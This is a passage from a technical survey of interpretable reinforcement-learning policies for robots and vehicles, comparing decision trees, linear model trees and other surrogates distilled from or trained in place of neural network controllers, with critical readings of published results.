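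Repairing the tree makes it differ more from the network. After the repair for freezing, Roth and colleagues' tree rotates the robot in states where the network may still stop, so the tree no longer explains the network there. The edited tree has to control the robot in place of the network, or engineers could let it override the network only in the edited leaves. A safety component that overrides a learned policy is called a shield, and König and colleagues point out that the shield must be proven safe.

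Engineers who want to keep the network can also try to verify it directly. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) find that the most mature tools check single decisions, for example by testing whether a policy could ever drive a robot forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A policy can pass every such check and still cause an accident through a series of small errors. Checking whole runs is much harder, because estimates of the robot's possible positions become less precise with every step.

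Trees are usually faster to check than neural networks. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs of a Pong controller could change before its action changed. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Network verifiers have since improved, so the gap may now be smaller.

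*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's deep trees can be easy for a program to check and still too large for a person to simulate. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 leaves each, and they suggest that auditors read only the 8-to-15-node parts that lead to collision-prone leaves. This helps only with known dangers. Verification is limited in the same way, because a program checks only the properties that someone thought to write down. A person who could read the whole tree might notice a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

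### What linear leaves would change

Almost all of these trees have constant leaves, and MSVIPER works only with a fixed list of actions. Linear leaves would allow continuous commands but make some faults harder to find. Suppose a leaf covers obstacle distances d from 0.5 to 3 metres and sets the forward speed to 0.3(d − 0.5) metres per second. The robot stops at 0.5 metres but drives normally at 3 metres, so a search for leaves labelled "stop" would miss this leaf.

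A program could instead calculate the lowest speed in each leaf. This is easy with axis-aligned splits, because a linear function over a box is lowest at a corner, and the sign of each coefficient determines which end of that input's range to use. The same calculation can prove limits on single commands. For example, it can prove that the speed in this leaf is never above 0.15 metres per second within one metre of an obstacle.

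Editing a linear leaf has wider effects than replacing one action. Adding 0.1 to the constant would stop the robot freezing, but it would also raise the speed throughout the leaf and change the size of the jump at its boundaries. Splitting the leaf first would limit the change to the states near the obstacle. Oscillation might be easier to repair with linear leaves than with constant ones, since reducing the coefficients of the turning command would make the robot turn more gently without new actions.

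Verifying whole runs also becomes more complicated, because the command now varies within each box. Suppose a robot's position x is between −1 and 1, its command is u = −0.5x, and its next position is x + u. The next position is then between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that treats x and u as independent would get −1.5 to 1.5, so its box would grow although the robot is moving towards zero. König and colleagues also use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that can follow linear movements exactly. But cutting a zonotope at a tree's thresholds is inexact, so this approach should work best for LMTs with few leaves.

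Linear leaves can also allow stronger proofs. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a cart-pole is stable, meaning that it settles at the upright position instead of merely staying up. Neither their network nor the constant-leaf tree copied from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. They therefore fitted a tree with two linear leaves to a conventional controller derived from the cart-pole's equations. A program proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree brings the pole to rest from any state in which all four inputs are within 0.03 of zero. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's physics, so it doesn't account for sensor noise, delay and mechanical play in a physical rig.

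## Simulated driving: trees with linear leaves trained directly, and what people understand

Engineers can make the tree the policy from the start and train it by reinforcement learning, instead of training it to copy a network. There is then no teacher for the tree to differ from.

Training a decision tree directly is difficult because deep reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small adjustments, and most small adjustments to a tree have no effect. If a car brakes when the gap ahead is below 20 metres, moving the threshold to 20.01 metres leaves the command unchanged in almost every state, which gives no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower the threshold.

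### Soft splits and the cost of conversion

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with gradual tests. In a differentiable decision tree, or soft tree, a state follows both branches at every node, and the tree blends their outputs smoothly, as Schöne and colleagues' trees do. For a tree with one test, the output is

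$$f(x)=\mu(x)\,y_{\text{true}}+(1-\mu(x))\,y_{\text{false}},\qquad \mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w\cdot x-b)}}$$

Here w holds the input weights, b is the threshold and α sets how steep the test is. The output changes with b at the rate −αμ(1 − μ)(y_true − y_false). The factor μ(1 − μ) is 0.25 at the boundary and almost zero far from it, so the threshold moves mostly in response to states near the boundary. Unlike greedy splitting, training adjusts all the tests and leaves together.

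Silva and colleagues recommend training such trees with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO, instead of Q-learning. They analysed a four-state task in which the best threshold was 2.5. The threshold would settle at only one point, 2.465, with policy gradients, but at any of five points with Q-learning, four of which were wrong.

Because blending makes a tree hard to read, Silva and colleagues converted the soft tree into an ordinary one after training. They kept only the input with the largest weight in each test, made the test a strict yes or no, and had each leaf return only its most probable action.

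Converting a test to use only one input can reverse its decision. Suppose a test has weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1. For inputs of 0.4 and 3, the weighted sum is 3.8, so the "true" branch dominates. If conversion keeps only the first input, the sum is 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the state goes down the other branch.

The table shows average rewards. In the wildfire task, two drones must stay close to spreading fires. In the StarCraft II task, three units search for enemies and fight them. The copied tree has constant leaves and was fitted to recordings of the best policy in each task.

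| Task | Network | Soft tree | Converted tree | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Conversion barely hurt performance in Cart Pole but ruined the Lunar Lander policy. The converted trees still beat the copied ones in every task. But the comparison makes direct training look better than it should, because Silva and colleagues made the copies without DAgger.

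### Keeping the splits hard during training

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) avoided conversion with interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs), which use strict, axis-aligned tests throughout training. Each leaf has a linear function for each command, usually with only a few inputs, so an ICCT is a linear model tree with sparse leaves.

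At each test, the program computes a soft result s, as in Silva and colleagues' trees, and rounds it to a hard result h, which is 0 or 1. It then uses

$$v=h+s-\mathrm{stop}(s)$$

where stop(s) has the same value as s but counts as a constant when the program calculates slopes. The two copies of s cancel, so v equals h and the state follows a single branch. But the slope of v is the slope of s, so the program still learns which way to move the threshold. In an example from the paper, s is 0.95 and the tree takes the "true" branch. A strict test would have a slope of zero there, while the soft one has a slope of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

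The same method selects the input for each test and the inputs for each leaf's functions. The slopes are only approximate, because the real output changes in jumps. In return, the tree that receives the rewards in training is the same tree that drives afterwards.

Engineers choose how many inputs each linear function may use. In one Lunar Lander tree with a single input per function, one leaf applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero. It sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's tilt plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the tilt minus 0.5. Eight-leaf trees with one input per function averaged 190.1 points, just under the 200 that count as success. The average was 258.4 with two inputs and 300.5 with all eight.

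### Driving against networks and distilled trees

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on four simulated driving tasks. In lane keeping, the policy steers a car along a curving lane. In the single-lane ring, it controls the acceleration of one car among 21 simulated human drivers to keep traffic flowing steadily. The multi-lane ring adds lane changes, and the figure-eight has a crossing in the middle.

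The baselines included networks of three sizes, converted soft trees, and constant-leaf trees distilled from the largest network, with and without DAgger. The table lists average rewards, with parameter counts in brackets.

| Policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 478.2 (69,377) | 121.7 (77,569) | 1,011.9 (83,458) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |
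| Distilled tree | −359.0 (766) | 123.2 (94) | 503.2 (1,022) | 831.1 (766) |
| Distilled tree, DAgger | 395.2 (46) | 121.5 (46) | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,113.8 (46) |
| Converted soft tree, linear leaves | −39,826.4 (253) | 97.9 (765) | 639.6 (2,189) | 245.5 (509) |
| ICCT, constant leaves | 374.2 (61) | 120.5 (61) | 1,271.7 (77) | 1,003.8 (61) |
| ICCT, two inputs per function | 458.5 (125) | 121.9 (125) | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,088.6 (125) |
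| ICCT, all inputs | 476.6 (253) | 120.7 (765) | 1,248.6 (2,189) | 994.1 (509) |

ICCTs with two inputs per function had hundreds of times fewer parameters than the largest network, yet they scored at most about 4% below it and clearly beat it in the multi-lane ring. Keeping the splits hard mattered greatly. In lane keeping, the soft tree with linear leaves scored 469.7 before conversion to hard splits and almost −40,000 afterward.

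The paper's headline figure, that ICCTs outperform networks by up to 33%, comes from comparing the best ICCT in the multi-lane ring, which scored 1,280.8, with the average of the three networks, one of which scored only 646.4. But the medium-sized network scored 1,239.5, about 3% behind the best ICCT.

Distillation also did better than the paper's conclusions suggest. A distilled tree had the highest score of any policy in both the single-lane ring and the figure-eight. Among trees with constant leaves, the DAgger tree beat the ICCT in three of the four driving tasks, although the difference in lane keeping was within the margin of error. Much of the ICCTs' advantage therefore seems to come from their linear leaves, not from direct training. Testing a distilled tree with linear leaves would separate the two effects, but Paleja and colleagues didn't do this.

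In a 2023 follow-up, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, the group added simulations of two real American highways. On a stretch of the I-94 in Michigan, the car must join at one ramp and leave at another, using 19 inputs about its own motion and the surrounding traffic. The best ICCT had four leaves and 49 parameters. In ten test runs, it had the highest average reward and no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A network with 862 parameters also had none of these, while one with 71,426 collided once, braked hard twice and attempted three unsafe lane changes.

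The other four ICCTs attempted between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes, so a small, readable tree isn't necessarily safe. Ten runs are also very few, since a policy that causes a collision in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without one.

### Iterative bounding

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) train a neural network so that its policy is always equivalent to a tree. They do this by changing the task's Markov decision process (MDP), the formal description of its states, actions and rewards.

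1. At the start of each decision, the network knows only the lowest and highest possible value of each input.
2. It can ask whether an input is above a certain value. This costs a small penalty and narrows the range for that input.
3. When it has asked enough, it takes a real action, and the ranges return to their full width.

Each question becomes a test in a tree, and each real action becomes a leaf. A program writes out the tree by giving the trained network the full ranges, recording its first question, and repeating this for both possible answers until every branch ends in an action. The tree reproduces the network's policy exactly.

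Topin and colleagues compared their method with VIPER on three small tasks. In one, where an agent has to make items in the right order, both methods earned almost the same reward, but VIPER's trees averaged about six levels and their method's about four. Their method's penalty for questions discourages unnecessary ones, whereas VIPER copies even the needless complications in its teacher's policy.

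Another task has three lanes. The first gives slightly less reward, but the other two contain potholes. A good network switches lanes to avoid the potholes, but a shallow tree can't store all their positions. VIPER still trained its tree to copy the lane changes, and the tree got little reward when the depth limit was tight. The directly trained tree stayed in the first lane, which is the better policy for a tree of that size. Topin and colleagues designed the task to show this effect, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does on real robots.

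Work on direct training has continued, for example in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) and *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### Can people work out what a tree will do?

The 2023 follow-up on ICCTs includes an online user study with 34 people, whose average age was 25. Each participant worked with three versions of a driving policy: an ICCT drawn as a tree, an ICCT written as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. They had to calculate the car's acceleration and lane-change commands from a list of input values. They did this three times per version, giving six answers for each.

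The researchers counted correct answers, timed participants and asked them to rate each version's interpretability on a 13-item questionnaire. Some participants worked on the multi-lane ring and others on the I-94. Some also saw a picture of the traffic.

On the I-94, participants calculated the tree's commands more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were faster with both the drawn tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 in each case). The drawn tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure. The advantage over the network also held on the multi-lane ring.

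Contrary to expectations, neither practice nor the picture of the traffic brought a significant benefit. Participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt. The researchers suggest that participants got tired or that the first question was easier because it involved fewer cars.

This is good evidence that people can simulate a small tree more easily than a network, but the task was mainly arithmetic. A four-leaf ICCT with two inputs per function needs two comparisons and four multiplications to produce both commands. The docking tree needs up to 12 comparisons and 40 multiplications, so the result may not apply to it. Participants also did not have to predict a manoeuvre, find a fault or decide when to take over. The ship displays are meant to help with those tasks but have not yet been tested.

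In an earlier study by Silva and colleagues, 15 participants predicted Cart Pole actions for five states with each type of policy. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a network, and rated both more usable and interpretable. The network was simplified, with binary weights and no activation functions. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up on it, so the study probably understates the difference.

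More recent studies use trees distilled from networks. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people a decision tree and scenes from the game Ms. Pac-Man, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded accuracy, response time and trust. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and a typical test is whether input 13 is at most 0.81. A person can follow such a test without knowing what it means for the game, so the tree may be simulatable in Lipton's terms, but it isn't decomposable.

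Someone who correctly predicts what a distilled tree will do can still be wrong about the network it was distilled from. In Qian and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiments, one tree chose the same action as its network in 78% of states, so a person who traced that tree perfectly would be wrong about the network in the other 22%.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task closer to what an operator needs. Participants watch two simulated agents search a disaster area and read text explanations of their behaviour. They judge whether each explanation is reasonable and helpful, and use it to predict the agent's next move. Comparing such predictions with the network's real actions would test both the tree's fidelity and the reader's understanding.

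### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so most researchers count leaves or parameters instead. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two other measures. It uses the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These match Lipton's distinction between the length of one path through a tree and the tree's total size.

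To make the comparison fair, they first rewrite every policy in plain Python as a sequence of simple operations. Without this step, policies with very different numbers of parameters get almost the same score, because optimised software hides the differences.

Kohler and colleagues applied the measures to about 40,000 policies distilled from existing networks, including linear functions, trees with axis-aligned or oblique splits, and small networks. Trees were easier to follow than networks by the time measure, but by the size measure a small network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy that best balanced readability and reward varied by task, with a small network doing best in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

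Like earlier user studies, the measures rank trees above networks for single decisions, but a computer's effort is a rough guide to a person's. A computer compares input 13 with 0.81 as quickly as it compares a car's speed with the speed limit, though only the second test means anything to a driver. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, which uses the number of leaves as its measure, likewise concludes that controlled user studies are still needed.

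### Training a tree or copying a network

The best argument for training trees directly is that the best small tree may follow a different strategy from the best network, as Topin and colleagues' pothole task shows. A program that only copies a network cannot discover that a simpler strategy would suit the tree better.

Paleja and colleagues put more weight on fidelity. They argue that an approximate explanation can mislead people, which is especially dangerous in driving. This is a strong objection to surrogates, but not to a distilled tree that replaces its network as the controller. When comparing such a tree with a directly trained one, the main questions are which drives better and which is easier to read.

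Distillation with DAgger produced 16-leaf trees that nearly matched or beat the largest network in two of the four driving tasks. Distillation is also convenient, because an engineer who wants a smaller tree can fit one without training another network, whereas direct training has to start again. This let Kohler and colleagues compare thousands of policies using networks that other people had already trained.

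For a new controller with a few dozen inputs, it makes sense to try both methods and compare trees of the same size and leaf type. If the directly trained tree performs as well as a network, there is little reason to use the network and explain it with a surrogate.

Training a tree directly can't explain a network that is already in use. An ICCT trained to dock the ship might be an excellent controller, but it would have learned its own way of docking, so its formulas would not explain why the existing network hit the quay. To find out why, an investigator needs a model fitted to the network and a measurement of how closely the two agree in the states before the accident.

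## Walking robots: how large a tree must grow

The docking tree had eight inputs and five commands. A walking robot often has more joints to control, and one badly timed step can make it fall. Researchers usually test such robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where a network sets the torque at each joint at every time step. Swimmer is a worm with two joints, Hopper is a single leg with three, and HalfCheetah and Walker2D each have two legs and six joints.

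### From a dozen leaves to a thousand

In the bachelor's thesis *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Cichocki used DAgger to copy TD3 networks into constant-leaf trees. Twelve leaves were enough to match the network on Swimmer and on balancing a pole on a cart. On Hopper, however, even trees with 1,000 leaves reached only about 3,000 points, compared with the network's 3,766, and trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored below 1,000.

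Hopper has only one more joint and three more inputs than Swimmer, so the number of joints can't explain the whole difference. Swimmer can't fall over, so it can make up for a poor stroke, but a poor landing ends Hopper's run, and it earns no more rewards.

Ringer and Tokic covered more tasks in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They distilled ready-made networks into trees with at most 1,024 constant leaves. The table shows average rewards.

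| Task | Inputs | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 2 | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The HalfCheetah tree lost 44% of the network's reward and the Walker2D tree lost 54%. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end if it falls, so early endings can't fully explain these losses. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves are too few. Each leaf returns one fixed set of six torques, so if every joint needed just four settings in all possible combinations, the tree would need 4⁶ = 4,096 leaves. A steady gait repeats a small fraction of these combinations, which may be why the tree can run at all.

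The Walker2D score overstates how well the robot walks, because the robot earns one point per step for staying upright. Standing still for 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000 points. Ringer and Tokic set their own threshold of 1,500 points for counting the task as solved. The tree's results also varied far more between runs than the network's, with a standard deviation of 1,061 compared with 401.

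On the discrete-command version of Lunar Lander, the tree scored 84 points higher than the network it was trained to imitate. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Such a tree may be a good controller, but the difference in performance makes it doubtful as a surrogate for the network.

### Rare states that decide a run

Cichocki's training runs show that a tree's average error can be a poor predictor of whether a robot will fall. One tree balanced the pole for all 10,000 steps. A tree from a few rounds later lasted only 597 steps, although it had almost the same structure and similarly small errors on the training data.

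The good tree kept the pole upright, so the new recordings contained hardly any states in which the pole was about to fall. Because the program weighted all states equally, it fitted the next tree mainly to easy ones. That tree dropped the pole repeatedly, which filled the recordings with critical states, and the scores recovered.

DAgger returns the best tree from any round, so these drops need not affect the final controller. But Cichocki warns that an expert who compared the two trees could easily approve the dangerous one. VIPER's weighting is a possible remedy, although its original form needs a fixed list of actions.

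### Pruning by use

Ringer and Tokic tested three ways to shrink their trees. Two of them cut the tree at a maximum depth or stop splitting where most of the recorded actions already agree. The third, which did best in most tasks, uses the tree's behaviour:

1. Run the tree and count how often each node is active.
2. Remove a batch of the least-used nodes, starting with about 32 in a tree of 1,024 leaves.
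3. Run the smaller tree. Keep the change if the reward is still high enough, and otherwise try each half of the batch separately.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that return the same action, and repeat until no more nodes can go.

The reward test in step 3 is essential because a branch that keeps a falling robot upright may be active in only one of a thousand time steps. Step 4 will probably merge few leaves for walking robots, since two leaves will rarely hold the same six torques.

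The text and the pseudocode give different rules for when to stop. Suppose the original tree scores 100, each change may lower the score by up to 5 points, and the lowest acceptable score is 80. Under the rule in the text, once the score reaches 80 it can't fall any further. The pseudocode uses the lower of two limits instead of the higher, so it would next accept 75, then 70, and so on.

The paper lists individual pruning steps only for the continuous Lunar Lander. Pruning the tree to 654 leaves lowered the score from 236.5 to 219.0, and pruning it to 121 leaves lowered the score to 136.8, but the score recovered to 206.4 with 32 leaves. At that point, pruning had removed 97% of the leaves and lowered the reward by 13%, and the tree still scored above the 200 points that count as success.

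The recovery might mean that the removed branches were harmful, but chance could also explain it. Scores at 121 leaves had a standard deviation of 158, so an average over ten runs would have a standard error of 50. Choosing the highest-scoring tree from a long series of noisy scores also tends to overstate its quality. For HalfCheetah and Walker2D, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* gives only curves, which show the reward generally falling as the tree shrinks and dropping sharply beyond some point. Pruning can't restore what the walking robots lost in distillation, so their trees need a different kind of leaf or a different way to divide the states.

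### Linear functions in nearest-neighbour regions

Deproost and colleagues changed both in May 2026. Each of their regions has its own linear function and contains the states nearest to its reference point, so the regions are Voronoi cells. The method needs 100 recorded runs of a TD3 network, as well as that network's critic, the second network that estimates Q.

1. Start with one region. Its reference point is the first recorded state.
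2. Assign every recorded state to its nearest reference point, and fit each region's linear function to the teacher's actions there.
3. In each region, find the states that are more than a set distance from the reference point.
4. Compute the linear function's action in each of these states, and ask the critic for its Q-value. Keep a fixed share of the states, those with the lowest values.
5. Group these states into clusters, and make the cluster centres new reference points, up to a limit per region and per round.
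6. Return to step 2. Stop when the number of regions settles or after a set number of rounds, and finish with a round of fitting.

The researchers compared this with a version that places new reference points at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs. In Simple Goal, an agent crosses a square while avoiding a pit. Bipedal Walker is a two-legged robot with 24 inputs and four motors.

| Task | Network | Critic: reward | Regions | Random: reward | Regions |
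|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic version used between about a third and just over half as many regions as the random version. For Bipedal Walker it also earned more reward, though still 28% less than the network. In Mountain Car and Lunar Lander the random version did slightly better, but it had more regions, so the results don't show which method places a given number of regions better.

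One Mountain Car policy has only three regions. In the middle one, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. A car at rest at x = −0.5 gets a force of −0.64, which pushes it up the left slope to build speed. On the way back, at x = −0.7 and v = 0.02, the force is 0.52, which pushes it right. In the last region, the force is always 1.

This is easy to follow, but Bipedal Walker's policy isn't. Each of its regions has 24 coordinates and 100 coefficients and constants, or about 14,500 numbers in total. The boundaries are also harder to read than axis-aligned splits. A state x is nearer to reference point cᵢ than to cⱼ if

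$$2(c_j-c_i)\cdot x<\lVert c_j\rVert^2-\lVert c_i\rVert^2$$

which is an oblique split on all the inputs. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that such boundaries may be too complex to offer insight.

The regions also depend on units. In Mountain Car, position covers a range of 1.8 and velocity a range of 0.14, so without rescaling, distance depends almost entirely on position. This probably explains why the three regions are nearly parallel bands along the track. Their shape doesn't mean that the network ignores velocity when it switches strategy.

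Gjærum and colleagues used LMTs in the docking study, but Deproost and colleagues describe it as an application of LIME in their survey of related work.

### A bad state or a bad action

The critic is meant to find states where a linear function is too simple. But a low Q-value can also mean that the robot is in a bad position, even if it chooses the best action. Suppose Mountain Car gives a reward of 100 at the hilltop and no other rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99. A state 100 steps from the top then has a value of about 37, and one 10 steps away about 90. If the linear function chooses the best action in the distant state, but its action in the near state lowers the return by 20, the Q-values are about 37 and 70. The method would add a region around the distant state, although the linear function needs improving only in the near one.

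The loss compared with the teacher's own action would separate the two cases:

$$L(s)=Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,\tilde\pi(s))$$

Here π is the teacher and π̃ is the linear function. L is 0 in the distant state and 20 in the near one. The recordings already contain the teacher's actions, so computing L needs only one more query to the critic per state. The result would still depend on a critic that may be inaccurate for actions the teacher rarely took.

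The published criterion is also not very selective. It keeps 80% of the candidate states in Mountain Car and 50% in Bipedal Walker, even if the linear functions already match the teacher everywhere. The distance limit and the caps on new regions may therefore control the result as much as the critic does. Deproost and colleagues partly offset this problem by using the fitting error to decide which regions to divide first. Comparing their criterion with L at equal numbers of regions would show how much it matters.

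### Eight linear functions trained directly

A robot with six joints doesn't necessarily need hundreds of regions. In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train eight linear controllers together with a linear rule that picks one at each step. This policy scored 4,224 on Walker2D, close to the 4,358 of a network with about 40 times as many parameters. On HalfCheetah it scored 7,310, well below the network's 11,810.

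Both scores are far above those of the 1,024-leaf trees, although the training methods and simulator versions differ. This suggests that linear formulas suit walking much better than constants. But on Swimmer the same method scored only 45, while Cichocki's 12-leaf tree came close to its teacher's score of 354. Networks that Vincze and colleagues trained with the same algorithm also did badly on that task, so a good teacher can matter more than the type of leaf.

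### Boosted models and formulas for a four-legged robot

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, worked with a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. They trained one network for each of four gaits (walking, trotting, pacing and bounding) and distilled each into three kinds of model:

- Gradient boosting machines add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.
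- Explainable boosting machines add up separate curves, each depending on one input or a pair of inputs.
- Symbolic regression searches for a formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine.

Ordinary DAgger gave unstable gaits, so the network and the student shared control within each run. The network first acted at every step, then at every second step, and finally at every eighth. Each gait needed ten minutes of simulated walking, compared with 205 hours to train its network.

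The boosted models reproduced 95% to 99% of the variance in the network's commands, and the formulas 66% to 73%. The formulas' typical error was therefore more than half as large as the normal variation in the commands. When the formulas controlled the robot alone, it couldn't keep going for more than a couple of gait cycles. The robot walked steadily under the boosted models. Acero and Li report that all of these models except the explainable one for walking matched or slightly beat their networks.

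Their explanations are less convincing. For most joints, the input that mattered most to the gradient boosting machines was a previous command, often to the same joint. Knowing that the hip moves because of its last command doesn't tell an engineer much about balance. The two kinds of boosted model also ranked different inputs as most important, although both copied the same network closely, so at least one ranking must be a poor guide to how the network works. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which one.

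Size is also a problem. With a common default of 100 small trees per joint, twelve joints would need 1,200 trees. An explainable boosting machine is easier to inspect because a person can plot each curve, but each command is still the sum of dozens of curves.

### Dividing a gait into phases

An explanation of walking may be easier to follow if it covers one part of the stride at a time. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) grouped a HalfCheetah network's states so that each group led as predictably as possible to the next. They found ten phases, including front-leg landing, pulling in the rear leg and flight. They then fitted an explainable boosting machine to each phase, much as a model tree fits a formula in each leaf.

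Each of nine phases was usually followed by one particular phase. After the remaining one, a flight phase, the robot either started a new stride or went through four extra phases to recover. The body's rate of rotation contributed much more to the commands before a recovery than before a normal stride. An average over the whole run would have hidden this, because the rate mattered little at other times.

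The phase models reproduced only 61% to 90% of the variance in the torques, with the lowest at front-leg landing. Yasui and colleagues argue that exact torques are unnecessary if the model shows which inputs matter. Acero and Li's conflicting rankings make that assumption risky even for much more accurate models. A better test would be to change the rate of rotation in the simulator during flight and see whether the network switches between the two patterns.

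### The number of inputs

In their comparison of about 40,000 distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues also looked for features of a task that predict how readable a good policy can be. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for the time needed to compute an action and 36% for the size of the policy, while the number of actions accounted for only 1% and 2%, respectively.

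This result follows partly from the measures, because every extra input adds a multiplication to a linear function, an oblique split or a network, so computing an action takes longer even if the input is useless. The comparison also covers only 16 tasks, and a HalfCheetah policy needs 3,000 points to count as solving its task, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored. Still, no small policy solved Seaquest, a video game with 180 inputs.

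Those 180 inputs are at least named quantities, such as the positions of objects. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and an object covers different pixels whenever it or the camera moves. So a test on one pixel has no stable meaning, and neither does that pixel's coefficient in a linear leaf.

### From camera images to named concepts

Researchers can use a neural network to reduce the image to fewer numbers, then fit a tree to those numbers. Qian and colleagues did this for Atari games, but their 16 numbers have no names. They also cut the printed trees to three levels for legibility, while their reported results come from the full trees.

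Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, used named concepts as the inputs to a decision tree at most seven levels deep. The tree chooses a robot arm's next skill, such as opening a microwave, and a separate controller carries out the movement. A language model proposes yes-or-no concepts for the task, such as "bread inside microwave". A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, labels the training images with these concepts. A smaller network learns to predict the labels, and the tree uses its predictions to choose the skill.

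They tested it on recordings from four real manipulation tasks and measured how much of each task it completed before its first wrong choice. It completed 95% of a task with a cola bottle and 37% of a coffee-making task. A vision-language model that chose skills directly completed 20% of the cola bottle task and 5% of the coffee task.

In one failure, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree's output was to open the door instead of closing it. The network had given "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the value to 1 corrected the output. The tree made it possible to trace the error to perception, but not to explain why the network's value was too low.

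Wen and colleagues fitted the tree to expert choices, so it doesn't explain an existing network. The tree also selects from a short list of skills. An LMT for motor commands would need concepts with continuous values, such as the distance from the gripper to the bread.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models in recent studies have up to 7 billion parameters, compared with about 166,000 weights in the docking network. Much of the work on explaining these models examines the network's internal workings instead of fitting a simpler model to its behaviour.

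Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found neurons associated with words such as "slow", "fast" and "up". In simulation, activating "fast" neurons made a robot arm's movements 28% larger on average than activating "slow" ones. This is evidence that the neurons affect the movement, and a feature attribution from a surrogate can't provide such evidence. But the result explains a general tendency, not why the arm made a particular movement.

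Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, asked whether such models aim for the object they see or repeat a path to a remembered place. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model was doing another. The model π0.5 followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. In tests with a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres before replaying the activity. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position and closed on the wrong block or empty air.

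Some of this is unsurprising, because the inserted activity replaced much of the model's response to the new scene. Grant and colleagues also cite tests without inserted activity, in which small changes in the objects' positions cut π0.5's success rate to 38% or less. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses similar methods to trace how π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, respond to altered instructions.

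A tree fitted to such a model could take measured positions of the arm and the objects as inputs instead of the images. But if a basket stood in the same place in every recording, we couldn't tell from the tree whether the model was moving the arm toward the basket or toward a memorized position. The two equal distances in the docking example cause the same problem.
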